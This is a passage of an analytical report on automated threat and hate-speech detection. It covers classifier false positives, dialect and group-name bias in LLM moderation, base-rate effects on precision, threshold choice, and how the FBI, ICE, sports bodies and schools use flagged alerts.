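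False positives explain much of Perspective's decline. Swearing appeared in 53% of GPT-4's harmless texts, for example to call a group amazing, compared with 17% of GPT-3.5's. Perspective correctly classified 82% of GPT-3.5's harmless texts but only 46% of GPT-4's. A detector can therefore become less accurate without any change to its code, because the texts it classifies have changed. Both LLMs are now old, and a newer one might write in other ways that mislead detectors.

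### What the labels measure

All these scores measure agreement with labels, and in most of the tests the labels came from people who had read only the words. Oostdijk and van Halteren counted a tweet as a threat if it declared an intention to hurt someone, damage their property or harm their animal. They thought many of the threats among their random tweets were bluster. The pupil's message would count as a threat under their definition even if the two pupils were friends who laughed about it afterwards.

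People also disagree about labels. Yuan and colleagues asked 293 students and university staff whether 20 offensive posts were hate speech. The original annotators had said yes to half of them. The average share of posts that participants called hate speech varied by personality type, from below half to 67.5%. When people differ this much, a model that disagrees with a label is not necessarily wrong.

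But some labels are plainly wrong. *Digital Guardians* (2025), a test on comments from German online newspapers, found labels that broke the dataset's own rules, and its researchers had to relabel part of the test set.

High agreement between annotators can also be misleading. Two annotators agreed 98% of the time on the YouTube comments, but Wester and colleagues report checking agreement on only 120 of the 9,845 comments. Fewer than 5% of the sentences in the collection are threats, so someone who marked every sentence harmless would match more than 95% of the labels.

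A product that detects hate speech well may still be bad at picking out threats, which are usually what the police need to see first. Paschalides and colleagues also had the decision models classify the kind of hateful conduct in a text, with threats as one of six categories. The best model scored 54 out of 100, and the researchers advised checking such labels before using them to escalate threats.

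Software that matched every label for threats would still leave the police with most of their work. According to DutchNews.nl's *Every day Dutch police check 200 threatening tweets* (2013), people in the Netherlands sent about 35,000 threatening tweets a day, and police considered 200 of them serious enough for a closer look. Software that detected threatening wording perfectly would have flagged all 35,000. Choosing the 200, or deciding which tweets were crimes, requires facts about the writer that the wording may not contain.

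The manifesto test is an exception, because its labels record who wrote each text and the manifesto writers had committed violence. It comes closer to measuring danger, but it mainly compared terrorists' writing with posts about everyday life. Van der Vegt and colleagues acknowledged that software, like a human reader, can easily tell an attack plan from a post about a hobby. They called for a harder comparison between violent texts by people who went on to attack someone and equally violent texts by people who never meant to.

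## Misread jokes, quotations, dialects and translations

"I'm going to kill you" can be a threat, but people also type it in jokes, lyrics, quotations and pleas for help, so the words alone don't show which is meant.

| What the writer is doing | What would settle it |
|---|---|
| Threatening someone | Earlier messages between the two people, and whether the recipient is afraid |
| Joking with a friend who gave away the end of a film | The friend's previous message, and the reply |
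| Posting a song lyric | Knowing the song |
| Quoting an abuser in order to condemn him | The rest of the post, or the post it answers |
| Reporting a threat they have received | Who said the words, and to whom |

If software misreads a victim's report, it marks the victim as dangerous. Complaints about racism can be misread in a similar way. *Evaluating LLMs for Detecting Demographic-Targeted Social Bias* (Majumdar, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a writer who objects that "they think every black person is a criminal". The writer repeats a racist stereotype to protest against it, and the researchers' data set rightly labels the sentence unbiased.

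Sarcasm is harder still, because the writer doesn't mean the words literally. Current LLMs look for sarcasm and can see it where there is none. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) gave four LLMs about 4,880 film reviews, and all four disagreed with the labels on the same 170. Nearly half of these were negative reviews that people had rewritten to be positive, and the models' explanations often mentioned leftover negativity or sarcasm. Some of the rewritten reviews may have kept a sarcastic tone, in which case the labels were wrong.

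### Dialect and identity since 2019

African American English is a dialect with its own grammar and vocabulary. Many African Americans and some other people use it. In 2019, two research teams found that hate speech classifiers treated it as a sign of abuse.

*The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) describes a classifier trained on about 25,000 tweets that paid online workers had labelled. The classifier wrongly marked 46.3% of inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in English more typical of white users. Google's Perspective gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" a score of 95%, although speakers of the dialect can use the second sentence just as innocently.

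Some of the bias came from the people who labelled the tweets. When Sap and colleagues asked workers whether tweets in the dialect could offend anyone, 42.5% of the answers were "yes". Among workers who were also told the tweet's likely dialect, the figure was 33.1%.

In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (2019), Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber trained classifiers on five sets of labelled tweets and ran them on a separate collection. One classifier marked 17.3% of tweets in African American English as offensive, against 6.5% of tweets in white-aligned English. Nobody had labelled the tweets in that collection, so the difference alone doesn't prove that the classifier was wrong. But when the researchers compared only tweets containing the same slur or swear word, the gap usually shrank without disappearing, which suggests that differences in vocabulary explained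 only part of it.

Newer models have the same problem with dialect. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (Dorn, Chance and colleagues, 2025) tested emotion-detection software on 875 tweets from Los Angeles. African American speakers of the dialect labelled the emotions in the tweets that used it heavily. GPT-4o-mini wrongly detected anger in those tweets 2.8 times as often as in the others. SpanEmo, a popular emotion classifier, had a false-positive rate for anger of 60% on those tweets and 25% on the others. The tweets dated from 2010 to 2014, only three annotators spoke the dialect, and GPT-4o-mini is now an old model. The study measured anger rather than threats, but police tools such as Tangles rate the sentiment of a person's posts, and the same error could make that person look hostile.

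Bias can also come from the name of a group. In September 2026, Wang and Song tested four LLMs for this (DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash) with HateCheck, a published set of short test sentences. They took 421 sentence templates, of which 325 were hateful and 96 were not, and filled each with seven groups in turn: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. Because only the group's name changed, any difference in a model's answers to the same template had to come from that name.

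Across all of HateCheck, including sentences outside those templates, GLM wrongly flagged 10.4% of the non-hateful statements about Black people. Its rate for every other group was 3.6% or less, a gap of at least 6.8 percentage points. When Wang and Song compared only identical sentences, GLM's rate for Black people was 3.6 points above the average for the other groups, with a margin of error from 0.2 to 7.8. Most of the original gap came from reclaimed slurs, which are insults that members of the insulted group use among themselves in a friendly or proud way. They accounted for 8 of GLM's 13 errors, and HateCheck includes such sentences for only some groups. The remaining gap therefore comes from at most five sentences.

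Mentions of Black people had little effect on GLM's results, but it still flagged friendly messages written the way some Black people talk to each other.

MiniMax had more trouble with counter-speech, which challenges hateful statements and often quotes them. It wrongly flagged 27 of 173 sentences (about 16%) that quoted hate to oppose it. Its explanations sometimes identified the words as a quotation but still described them as hateful. These errors were spread evenly across the groups, so comparing groups would not reveal them.

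The models also missed hate against women more often than the same hate against other groups. Hy4's miss rate for women was 8.3 percentage points above its average for the other groups, and DeepSeek's was 4.4 points above. GLM labelled "I really am just going to murder that woman" a "hyperbolic expression of frustration", but labelled the same sentence about a trans person an explicit threat. Giving the models a definition of hate speech that listed sex as a protected characteristic did not clearly close the gap. The definition also made Hy4 miss more hate against immigrants, because it didn't mention them.

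Current LLMs seem much less likely than older classifiers to flag a harmless sentence merely for naming a group. Davidson and colleagues recall that Perspective used to give high toxicity scores to sentences like "I am a gay man". But the 2026 test changed only the group a sentence was about, not its dialect, so it can't show whether the dialect bias found in 2019 persists. It also used invented sentences and four models from Chinese companies, which may not behave like the models police use.

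### What local readers saw in Chicago's posts

Desmond Patton, a social work researcher, has long studied how young people in Chicago gangs write online. This work began with Gakirah Barnes, a 17-year-old gang member who posted more than 27,000 tweets before her death in April 2014. For *Using Natural Language Processing and Qualitative Analysis to Intervene in Gang Violence* (2016), Patton, McKeown and colleagues hired two young men from a Chicago neighbourhood with high rates of violence to explain 800 tweets by Barnes and people in her network. Threatening posts often followed posts mourning someone who had been shot, so a classifier that scores one post at a time would detect the threat but miss the grief behind it.

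Frey, Patton and colleagues (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence and Inclusion*, describe how two former gang members helped their team interpret tweets. One tweet seemed to deny involvement in a killing, but the two recognised it as a lyric by the Chicago rapper Lil Durk. Without their help, the team would have labelled it as aggression.

Local knowledge could also make a harmless-looking post more alarming. A clapping-hands emoji could stand for shooting someone. A post about smoking "Jay" mocked a rival gang member whom the writer had allegedly killed, though it looked like a remark about marijuana.

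In the largest comparison, local readers saw more aggression than social work students did. For *Annotating Twitter Data from Vulnerable Populations* (2019), Patton, Blandfort and colleagues asked two Chicago residents and two social work students to label 1,851 tweets with images. The students labelled 2.9% and 4.8% of the tweets as aggressive, while the residents labelled 13.4% and 20.3%. Many of the disagreements involved hand gestures. The residents knew, for example, that pointing a gang's sign downwards insults that gang.

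The researchers suggest that the residents were more cautious because a missed threat could lead to the death of someone they knew, while the students may have been anxious not to stereotype young Black people. The figures don't show how much of the difference came from these motives and how much from knowledge of gestures and people. The researchers also didn't compare the labels with later violence, so the study doesn't show which group identified danger more accurately.

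The residents sometimes saw less aggression than the students did. *Multimodal Social Media Analysis for Gang Violence Prevention* (2018) reports that students took raised middle fingers as disrespectful, while local experts considered them neutral. Disagreements arose most often because only some readers knew the person in the picture, including whether that person was dead or in prison, and better language software would not supply that information.

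### Translation and languages with little training data

In October 2017 a Palestinian building worker in the West Bank posted a photo of himself leaning on a bulldozer, captioned "good morning" in Arabic. Facebook's software translated the caption into Hebrew as "attack them". The newspaper Haaretz reported that Israeli police arrested him on suspicion of planning an attack with the bulldozer, questioned him for several hours, and released him when they realised the mistake. No Arabic-speaking officer had read the post before the arrest. Facebook apologised.

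A mistranslation misleads everyone who relies on it, just as a wrong word in a transcript does. The picture of the bulldozer seemed to confirm the false caption. An Arabic speaker could have cleared the man in seconds by reading the original.

Software that processes the original language avoids this error but works less well in some languages. In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) tested five freely available systems in 11 languages, using hateful sentences without slurs or swearing and harmless ones that resembled hate, such as counter-speech. One system was PolyGuard, an LLM trained to moderate 17 languages, including Arabic and Hindi. The Hindi sentences were in the Latin alphabet, as people often write the language online.

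| | English | Arabic | Hindi in Latin letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless look-alikes that PolyGuard flagged | 61% | 69% | 57% |
| Hateful sentences that PolyGuard missed | 1% | 16% | 40% |
| PolyGuard's ranking score | 87 | 59 | 54 |
| Native speakers' score | 99 | 86 | 92 |

The ranking score is the percentage of pairs, each with one hateful and one harmless sentence, in which PolyGuard gave the hateful sentence the higher score. Random guessing would score 50. The native speakers' score, which is comparable to the ranking score, is the average of their accuracy on hateful sentences and their accuracy on harmless ones. Native speakers could usually tell hateful sentences from harmless ones that resembled them, but in Arabic and Hindi the software did little better than chance.

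When Sabadin and colleagues compared two sizes of Qwen3Guard, another moderation model, the larger one widened the gap between languages. It raised the average ranking score only from 55 to 59 in Arabic and made no difference in Hindi, but raised the score from 65 to 81 in the other nine languages.

The researchers chose difficult sentences, so PolyGuard would flag far fewer ordinary messages. Its developers also built it to judge requests to chatbots rather than social media posts. But none of the 11 languages is truly short of training data, so smaller languages probably fare worse. All three researchers have ties to Tuteliq, which sells an alternative kind of detection, though they didn't test its products.

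A low false-positive rate can make a tool look fair even when it fails to detect abuse. In the same test, a keyword list flagged none of the harmless Hindi sentences, but it also missed all the hateful ones because its Hindi entries were in a different alphabet from the test sentences.

### What the remedies cost

More context would help with nearly every case in this section. *Detecting Gang-Involved Escalation on Social Media Using Context* (2018) found that the emotions and content of a user's recent posts were important for predicting aggression and grief. Sometimes a message can't be interpreted without knowing the relationship between the two people. Sabadin and colleagues give the example of "don't tell your mum about our chats", which could come from an adult grooming a child or from a sibling planning a surprise present.

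Using earlier posts as context reduces privacy, because software has to collect them along with the replies of people whom nobody suspects. An operator could limit this by fetching context only after the software flags a message. That would still identify some jokes and lyrics, but it would miss threats in harmless-looking words, such as the post about "Jay", because the software wouldn't flag them and so wouldn't fetch their context.

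Community annotators are useful when interpreting posts requires local knowledge. With their help, Frey and colleagues built a program that labelled parts of speech in gang members' tweets with 89.8% accuracy, compared with 81.5% for an existing tool made for Twitter. But the work takes time and money. The former gang members at first left out important details because they assumed everyone knew them, and they sometimes disagreed with each other. Gang conflicts also change, so the labels go out of date, and labels that are accurate for one neighbourhood may be wrong for the next.

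Police may not be able to get this help. In 2016 Patton's team planned to offer its tools to both government and community organisations. By 2018 it had decided to share its data and methods with violence prevention groups but not with the police, because it feared officers would use them to arrest more young people of colour. The groups also need residents to trust that talking to them won't lead to an arrest. Even if police recruited local annotators, the Chicago results suggest flags could increase.

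A model can also learn from a community's writing without new annotators, but the gains so far look small. Dorn and colleagues tested Latimer, a version of GPT trained further on sources such as oral histories and community publications. It wrongly detected anger in African American English tweets 2.6 times as often as in other tweets, compared with 2.8 times for GPT-4o-mini.

Setting a separate threshold for each language is the easiest change to make to the software. One classifier that Sabadin and colleagues tested gave a typical harmless sentence a score of 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese, so a shared threshold of 0.5 flagged the Portuguese sentence but not the French one. A higher threshold for Portuguese would correct that imbalance, but the classifier would also miss more hate in that language. In Arabic, where PolyGuard barely ranked hateful sentences above harmless ones, any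 threshold would either flag many harmless sentences or miss many hateful ones.

Setting these thresholds properly also requires test sentences from native speakers. If the usual error rate is 10%, an operator needs about 200 sentences per language for an 80% chance of detecting an error rate 10 percentage points higher in one language. Detecting a 5-point difference takes about 800. False positives and missed hate need separate sets of sentences, so checking 11 languages would take about 4,400 sentences for the larger difference and 17,600 for the smaller one.

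Another problem with setting a separate threshold for each dialect is that the software would first have to guess the writer's dialect, which for African American English often means guessing their race. A higher threshold would wrongly flag fewer of the dialect's speakers, but it would also miss more of the real threats they send to one another.

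## Thresholds, and why rare threats produce many false alarms

The share of flags that are correct depends on how well the software sorts messages and how common threats are. If the software has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 10%, half of its flags are correct when one message in ten is a threat, but fewer than 1% are correct when only one in a thousand is.

### How to calculate precision

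Precision depends on three numbers: the recall r, the false-positive rate f and the base rate b, which is the share of all screened messages that are real threats. Among N messages there are bN threats, and the software flags rbN of them. There are also (1 − b)N harmless messages, of which it flags f(1 − b)N. Dividing the correct flags by all the flags removes N:

precision = rb / (rb + f(1 − b))

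In the Korean forum test by Kwon and Kim, GPT-4 flagged every threat and 2.1% of the harmless titles, so r is 1 and f is 0.021. One title in five was a threat, and at that base rate the formula gives a precision of 92%. Threats on a real forum are much rarer. If one post in 10,000 were a threat, the result would be:

precision = 0.0001 / (0.0001 + 0.021 × 0.9999) = 0.0047

Fewer than 0.5% of the flags would be correct. In a million posts, GPT-4 would flag all 100 threats and about 21,000 harmless posts. The figure of one in 10,000 is an assumption, but precision would be low at any plausible rate:

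| Share of posts that are threats | Precision | Harmless posts flagged for each threat flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5 (the test) | 92% | 0.08 |
| 1 in 100 | 32% | 2 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.5% | 21 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.47% | 210 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.05% | 2,100 |

Better recall can't help here, because GPT-4 already found every threat. If one post in 10,000 is a threat, its false-positive rate would have to fall from 2.1% to about 0.01% for half of its flags to be correct. A current model might come much closer to that, but a test of this size couldn't confirm it. A model that made no mistakes on 500 harmless titles could still have a false-positive rate as high as 0.6%. To be 95% confident that the rate was below one in 10,000, a tester would need the model to classify about 30,000 harmless posts without an error.

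Flags with a precision of 0.47% can still be useful. They reduce a million posts to about 21,000, and a flagged post is 47 times as likely to be a threat as a post picked at random. But a flag is very weak evidence against the person who wrote the post, who is harmless in more than 99 cases out of 100.

### Abuse of athletes

Sports organisations publish some of the best figures for checking this arithmetic. Many use Threat Matrix, a service from the company Signify Group, to scan public comments aimed at athletes. Software flags possible abuse, human analysts check it, and the worst cases go to the police.

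The International Tennis Federation (ITF, 2025) reported that Threat Matrix analysed 1.6 million posts and comments in 2024. Analysts verified about 8,000 as abusive, violent or threatening. The police received evidence on 15 accounts, three of which went to the FBI.

The base rate of verified abuse was therefore 0.5%. Suppose the software had a recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 1%. It would have flagged 7,600 of the abusive posts and 15,920 of the harmless ones, so about 32% of its flags would have been right.

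Both the recall and the false-positive rate in this example are assumptions, because the ITF did not publish how many posts the software flagged and nobody counted the abusive posts it missed. The base rate is also uncertain, because it is calculated as if the 8,000 verified posts were all the abuse.

Messages serious enough for the police are much rarer than abusive ones. If each of the 15 accounts had sent one such message, those messages would make up about one post in 107,000. Software that looked only for them, with the same assumed error rates, would be right about once in every 1,100 flags. Some of the accounts may have sent several, which would make that rate slightly higher.

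The WTA, which runs the women's tennis tour, reported that more than 1.2 million posts were analysed for the 2025 season and more than 12,000 were categorised as abusive (WTA, 2026). Of these, 3,726 were serious abuse, which includes violent, sexual and racist messages and targeted threats. The tennis bodies referred 35 accounts, belonging to 12 people, to law enforcement. Abuse made up about 1% of posts, twice the share in 2024. With the same assumed recall and false-positive rate, that increase alone would raise precision from 32% to 49%.

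Published counts for tennis also depend on which players they include. *Threat Matrix identifies 12,000 abusive posts since January launch* (McLean, 2024) gave 2.47 million posts and about 12,000 abusive ones for January to October 2024, more than the later report gave for the whole year. The earlier count covered everyone playing at Wimbledon and the US Open, including the men on the ATP tour, whom the later report left out. About 0.5% of posts were abusive in both counts.

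Signify Group's *Online Abuse in NCAA Championships* reports that the company's software flagged 65,812 of 1,332,307 messages in American college sport in the 2024–25 season, and that analysts verified 3,916 of those as abusive. Precision was 6%, and the false-positive rate was about 4.7%. If the tennis software had produced false positives at that rate, its precision in 2024 would have been about 9%, not 32%.

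FIFA, football's world governing body, runs a similar service and has also published counts of flagged posts. FIFA (2026) covers the group stage of the men's World Cup, and an earlier FIFA release covers the 2025 Club World Cup. The last three columns of this table follow from the published counts:

| Event | Posts analysed | Flagged for review | Found abusive | Precision | Share of posts found abusive | False-positive rate |
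|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| College sport, 2024–25 | 1.33 million | 65,812 | 3,916 | 6% | 0.3% | 4.7% |
| Club World Cup, 2025 | 5.9 million | 179,517 | 20,587 | 11% | 0.3% | 2.7% |
| World Cup group stage, 2026 | 6 million | 225,000 | 89,000 | 40% | 1.5% | 2.3% |

The precision of FIFA's service more than tripled between the two tournaments, while its false-positive rate barely changed. If the false-positive rate at the Club World Cup had also been 2.3%, precision there would have risen only from 11% to about 13%. Most of the improvement therefore came from the larger share of posts found abusive. FIFA says technical improvements helped its service detect more abuse, so better recall may explain part of that larger share.

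These figures measure how well the software finds abuse, and most abuse is not a threat. Signify put 6% of the verified college posts, about 235, in its "violence" category, which is one for every 280 flags. The NCAA, which runs American college championships, reported that the software flagged 54,096 posts during the 2025 basketball tournaments (NCAA, 2025). Analysts confirmed 3,161 of them as abusive or threatening. Signify investigated accounts in 103 cases and referred 10 matters to law enforcement, or one for every 5,400 flags.

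### Choosing a threshold from the costs of errors

Decision theory gives a rule for choosing the threshold if the operator can say how bad a false positive is compared with a missed threat.

Let C(FP) be the cost of a false positive, C(FN) the cost of a false negative, and p the probability that a message is a real threat. If the software flags the message, the expected cost is (1 − p) × C(FP), because the flag does harm only if the message is harmless. If the software doesn't flag it, the expected cost is p × C(FN). Flagging is the cheaper choice when

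(1 − p) × C(FP) < p × C(FN)

which rearranges to

p > C(FP) / (C(FP) + C(FN))

If missing an attack is as bad as visiting a harmless person, the threshold is 50%. If a police force considers a missed attack as bad as 1,000 visits to harmless people, the threshold falls to 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. The force should then visit even people who are about 99.9% likely to be harmless, and accept up to 1,000 wrong visits for each attack it prevents.

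Under that rule, the police would visit everyone GPT-4 flagged in the forum example, because 0.47% is higher than 0.1%. They would make about 21,000 visits for every million posts. But the 0.47% is the chance that a flagged post is a threat, whereas the rule weighs the harm of a missed attack. If only one threat in a hundred would lead to an attack, the chance that a flagged post would lead to one is about 0.005%, far below the threshold. Visiting everyone flagged would be justified only if at least 21% of the threats would otherwise lead to attacks.

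The rule also assumes that a visit always prevents the attack. If visits prevent only half the attacks, the threshold doubles to about 0.2%.

Any threshold implies a judgment about how bad a missed threat is compared with a wrong flag, even though some people will object to making that comparison. If a school flags only messages with at least an 80% probability of being a threat, it is treating a missed threat as a quarter as bad as a wrong flag. Few principals would say they believe that, so the school has more likely accepted the supplier's setting without working out what it implies.

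The score is often not a true probability either. Suppose that half of a classifier's training messages were threats, and that 87% of the training messages scoring 0.87 were threats. The odds are then 0.87 to 0.13, or about 6.7 to 1. If only one message in 10,000 is a threat where the school uses the software, multiplying those odds by 1/9,999 brings the probability down to about 0.07%. A message scoring 0.87 would fall just below the threshold for a force that considers a missed attack as bad as 1,000 wrong visits.

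The consequences of acting on a flag also differ from one step to the next. An analyst can open and close a flagged post in a minute, while a police visit can frighten a family and take up an officer's afternoon. It therefore makes sense to set a low threshold for the analyst's review and a much higher one for the visit. OpenAI lowered a threshold of the second kind when it loosened its test for referring users to the police.

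The organisation that sets the threshold rarely bears the consequences of both false alarms and missed threats. A visit prompted by a false alarm mostly harms the person visited, while a police force or company takes the blame for an attack it failed to prevent. This gives the organisation a reason to set the threshold lower than the public might choose. When its own staff have to read the flags, it also has a reason to set the threshold higher.

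### How the FBI scores tips

The FBI's tip line uses scores and thresholds on a large scale. In 2024 the bureau was receiving an average of 4,300 calls and electronic tips a day, according to The Washington Times (2024). Software that government documents call "Complaint Lead Value Probability" scores the tips in a database called the Threat Intake Processing System.

According to the Department of Justice's 2023 list of its AI systems, the software came into use on 5 September 2019. It uses the text of an electronic tip or the synopsis of a call to calculate a score, which is the estimated probability that the tip has "lead value". A tip has lead value if, for example, it contains a threat to life, or if staff would refer it to another agency or draft an entry for Guardian, the FBI's threat-tracking system.

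The software learned from past decisions by the people who review these tips, so its score predicts what a reviewer would do, not necessarily whether anyone is in danger. If reviewers closed a certain kind of tip too readily, the software will probably give similar tips low scores.

One way the FBI uses the scores is to order the queue of calls and electronic tips. According to an earlier Department of Justice list, people review the highest-priority tips first. A real threat with a low score waits longer, but a person should still review it.

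The FBI receives so many social media posts that the software forwards only those scoring above a set threshold into the system. A real threat that scores below the threshold gets no human review in that system. The department's list doesn't give the threshold or the share of posts below it.

The FBI could estimate how many threats it discards by having staff read a random sample of the posts below the threshold. But the rarity of threats, which produces so many false alarms, also makes missed threats hard to count. If one discarded post in 10,000 were a real threat, staff would have to read about 30,000 posts to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

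Emails the FBI released in response to a records request show that its staff expected the algorithms it uses on threat tips to miss some threats. FedScoop's *The FBI is using AI to mine threat tips* describes an email from September 2019 in which an FBI IT supervisor wrote that the algorithms were "up and running" on the bureau's servers. MITRE, a nonprofit that does technical work for the government, had supplied the algorithms. The FBI still had to consider which thresholds to use.

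In the email, the supervisor discussed two tips that "would have been closed in the new workflow". The supervisor stressed that the sample was very small, and expected the software to save staff from reviewing "junk tips" several times. But the supervisor also warned colleagues not to expect the algorithm to catch everything, and said there would "undoubtedly be cases like this" once the system went live.

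The email doesn't establish that the software closed tips no person had read, since fewer reviews of a junk tip could mean one instead of three. The email also doesn't show what the two tips were about, because the FBI redacted how they had been marked. The FBI also redacted a section on "scores" that may have covered the algorithms' accuracy, and it declined to answer FedScoop's questions. A privacy assessment that the government approved for the database in 2020 doesn't mention AI.

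Officials have since described a safer way to use the software. According to MeriTalk, Cynthia Kaiser, a senior official in the FBI's Cyber Division, said in June 2024 that it checks the synopsis after a person has reviewed the tip, to find anything that person missed. Used this way, the software can add work but can't keep staff from seeing a threat. Another official, Jacqueline Maguire, said the bureau continued to "have a human assess every tip". MeriTalk's account of her remarks adds that AI can also flag tips that staff seem to have handled differently from similar ones.

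### The FBI director's claims of success

In May 2026 Kash Patel, the FBI's director, wrote that AI "had no role at the Bureau" when he arrived and was now central to everything it did, according to Washington Examiner's *Kash Patel says he uses AI everywhere at the FBI* (2026). The first claim is wrong, since the Justice Department's own lists record tip scoring from 2019. Besides scoring tips, the newer tools he described transcribe the call, draft a summary of the threat and search the database for related tips. Every tip receives a lead value, which brings the most threatening calls to the examiners' attention.

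According to the Washington Examiner's *Kash Patel credits AI with stopping attacks*, Patel said that the bureau stopped a school massacre in North Carolina because it received a tip and could "triage it with artificial intelligence". He also credited AI with preventing a school shooting in New York after a tip from companies working with the bureau.

In both cases somebody had already noticed the danger and told the FBI, so the software's contribution would be the time it saved. How much that helped depends on where the tip would have been in the queue without a score and how soon the attack was due, and Patel gave neither detail. A few hours could matter a great deal if a gunman planned to act the next morning. But even two confirmed successes among more than a million tips a year wouldn't show how many urgent tips received low scores.

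Patel also said that human staff alone "would never sift through them all". If staff still read every tip, as Maguire had said, a low score only delays when a tip is read. Otherwise, a tip with a low score may go unread, so the score's accuracy matters much more. Public statements do not make clear whether staff still read every tip in 2026.

Figures on outcomes are scarce as well. The FBI's office in Tampa, Florida, tracked 580 threat cases in 2025, and 2% of them, or about 12, ended in a federal arrest, an agent told FOX 13 (*Social media threats spike across Bay Area*). The figure doesn't count arrests by local police, and agents can resolve a threat without arresting anyone, so it doesn't measure the precision of the office's threat reports. It does suggest that most threats the FBI considers worth tracking don't end in a federal prosecution.

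### How ICE sorts tips

On 2 May 2025, the US immigration agency, ICE, began using an LLM to process the tips it receives. The agency bought the tool from the software company Palantir, according to *AI-Enhanced ICE Tip Processing*, an entry in the Department of Homeland Security's 2025 list of AI systems. For each tip submitted online, the LLM writes a short English summary and recommends a category from a fixed list of case types. The analyst sees the summary before the details.

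| | FBI | ICE |
|---|---|---|
| Output | A score for lead value | A summary and a recommended case category |
| What the model learned from | Past decisions by the FBI's tip reviewers | Public data, with no further training on ICE's tips |
| Effect on the order of work | High-scoring tips go first | Staff can find tips in urgent categories sooner |
| Published threshold | None, though one exists for social media posts | None |

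The categories in ICE's tool can have much the same effect as a threshold, although operators have no score to adjust. If the LLM puts an urgent tip in a routine category, analysts may get to it later. The summary could also leave out the one sentence that makes a tip urgent. Tips in other languages carry more risk because the analyst first sees the English summary and has to click a button to translate the full description. When the Palestinian worker's "good morning" was mistranslated as "attack them", the police acted on the translation without reading the original.

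ICE's tips cover many subjects, and the department describes the tool as a way to save staff time rather than as a threat detector, and classes it as "not high-impact". The inventory entry contains no error rates. ICE could easily measure the tool's accuracy by comparing the categories it recommended with the ones analysts chose, although analysts who see the recommendation first may just accept it.

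### What the alerts in Lawrence, Kansas, can and can't show

Few organisations that use this software publish what became of their alerts, but reporters obtained data on the public schools in Lawrence, Kansas, through a records request. Lurye reported that Gaggle sent the district more than 1,200 alerts in ten months, and that officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be nonissues. Homework set off more than 200 of the false alarms. A former pupil, one of several now suing the district, said Gaggle had flagged her for editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health".

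The figure of about one-third doesn't measure the precision of Gaggle's software alone. If it did, the software would have performed far better than Social Sentinel did at the University of North Texas, where the police chief estimated that one alert in a thousand needed action.

Gaggle says its reviewers check for false positives before alerting a district, according to the AI Incident Database. Suppose the software flagged 4,000 items, of which 400 mattered, and reviewers discarded 2,800 of the harmless ones. The district would receive 1,200 alerts and find a third of them useful, but the software's precision would be only 10%. If the software had instead flagged only those 1,200 items and reviewers had discarded none, its precision would be 33%. The district would see the same figures in both cases, so it couldn't work out the software's precision from them.

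Human screening helps so much because threats are much more common among flagged messages than among all messages. If a reviewer recognises 95% of real threats and wrongly passes on 5% of harmless messages, the review would raise precision, the share of flags that are right, from 32% to 90% in the tennis example, but only from 0.47% to about 8% in the forum example. Both results assume that the reviewer makes different mistakes from the software, but the two may well mistake the same ambiguous joke for a threat.

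In the first weeks after the Lawrence school district launched Gaggle in November 2023, the system recorded 408 detections and sent schools 188 alerts, according to Lawrence Journal-World's *New security system that monitors students’ computer use has ‘inundated’ district*. The other 220 detections were presumably minor violations such as swearing, which Gaggle stores without alerting anyone. About 95% of the alerts were for non-urgent "questionable content", and nine were for urgent "potential student situations". The district's older keyword filter, which was still running, produced 546,572 detections in the same period, more than 1,300 for each one from Gaggle. The district said a large majority of these were false because the filter couldn't take context into account.

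The alerts also covered very different problems, including suicide, violence, drugs, harassment and suspected nudity. Suppose that 1,000 of Lawrence's 1,200 alerts concerned self-harm and other problems, and 400 of those were genuine, while the remaining 200 concerned violence and were all false. A third of all the alerts would be genuine, but the precision for violent threats would be zero. The alerts about violence could also have been much more reliable than the rest.

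This mixture is common. Fortune (2025) reported that in Vancouver, Washington, Gaggle marked over 1,000 documents as possible signs of suicide and almost 800 as possible threats of violence. Signs of suicidal thoughts are probably much more common among teenagers than plans for an attack, so software with the same recall and false-positive rate for both would have higher precision for suicide. A single precision figure for all alerts would make its violence alerts look more reliable than they are.

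"Nonissue" is also a loose label. On 1 December 2023, threatening language in a pupil's email account led to a brief lockdown at one of Lawrence's high schools. Officials decided nobody had made a threat, but the district said the system had "worked as intended". One official could record that alert as a false alarm and another as a success. The threshold also changed when the district later adjusted the settings to reduce false alerts, after Gaggle wrongly detected nudity in pupils' photographs.

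Officials credit Gaggle with detecting dozens of imminent threats. If there were 50, they would make up about 4% of the 1,200 alerts, or one in 24. A district could reasonably decide that reading 24 alerts to find one such pupil was worth the time, but having the police visit all 24 would be harder to defend. The records also can't be used to calculate recall, the share of all real threats that Gaggle detected, because they contain only what Gaggle reported.

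To measure the software's precision, a district would need to know, for each category, how many items the software flagged, how many the company's reviewers removed, and how many of the remaining alerts the school found to be genuine. Lawrence has since switched to another AI monitoring product, according to the Lawrence Times, so its existing figures may not describe the alerts its staff receive now.

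## Human review, police response and the cost of a wrong flag

Someone usually reads a flagged message before the police hear about it. This reviewer may work for a monitoring company, a school or a chatbot maker, which affects what they can check. A company's reviewer has the text and perhaps some of the account's history. School staff know the pupil and can ask her what she meant. Police officers can look up earlier reports and visit the writer, but the visit itself harms a writer who poses no threat.

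### What a reviewer can check, and how quickly

A reviewer can read the messages before and after the flagged one in a minute or two, and a school can often ask the recipient whether the message was frightening. Finding out whether the writer owns a gun or has begun preparing an attack takes much longer, and a company can rarely do it at all.

Companies publish little about how long their decisions take. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) gives a target of under an hour for reviewing self-harm cases. A small team of trained people reviews each case before any notice goes to a friend or relative whom the adult user has chosen. OpenAI's April 2026 account of violence cases gives no such target.

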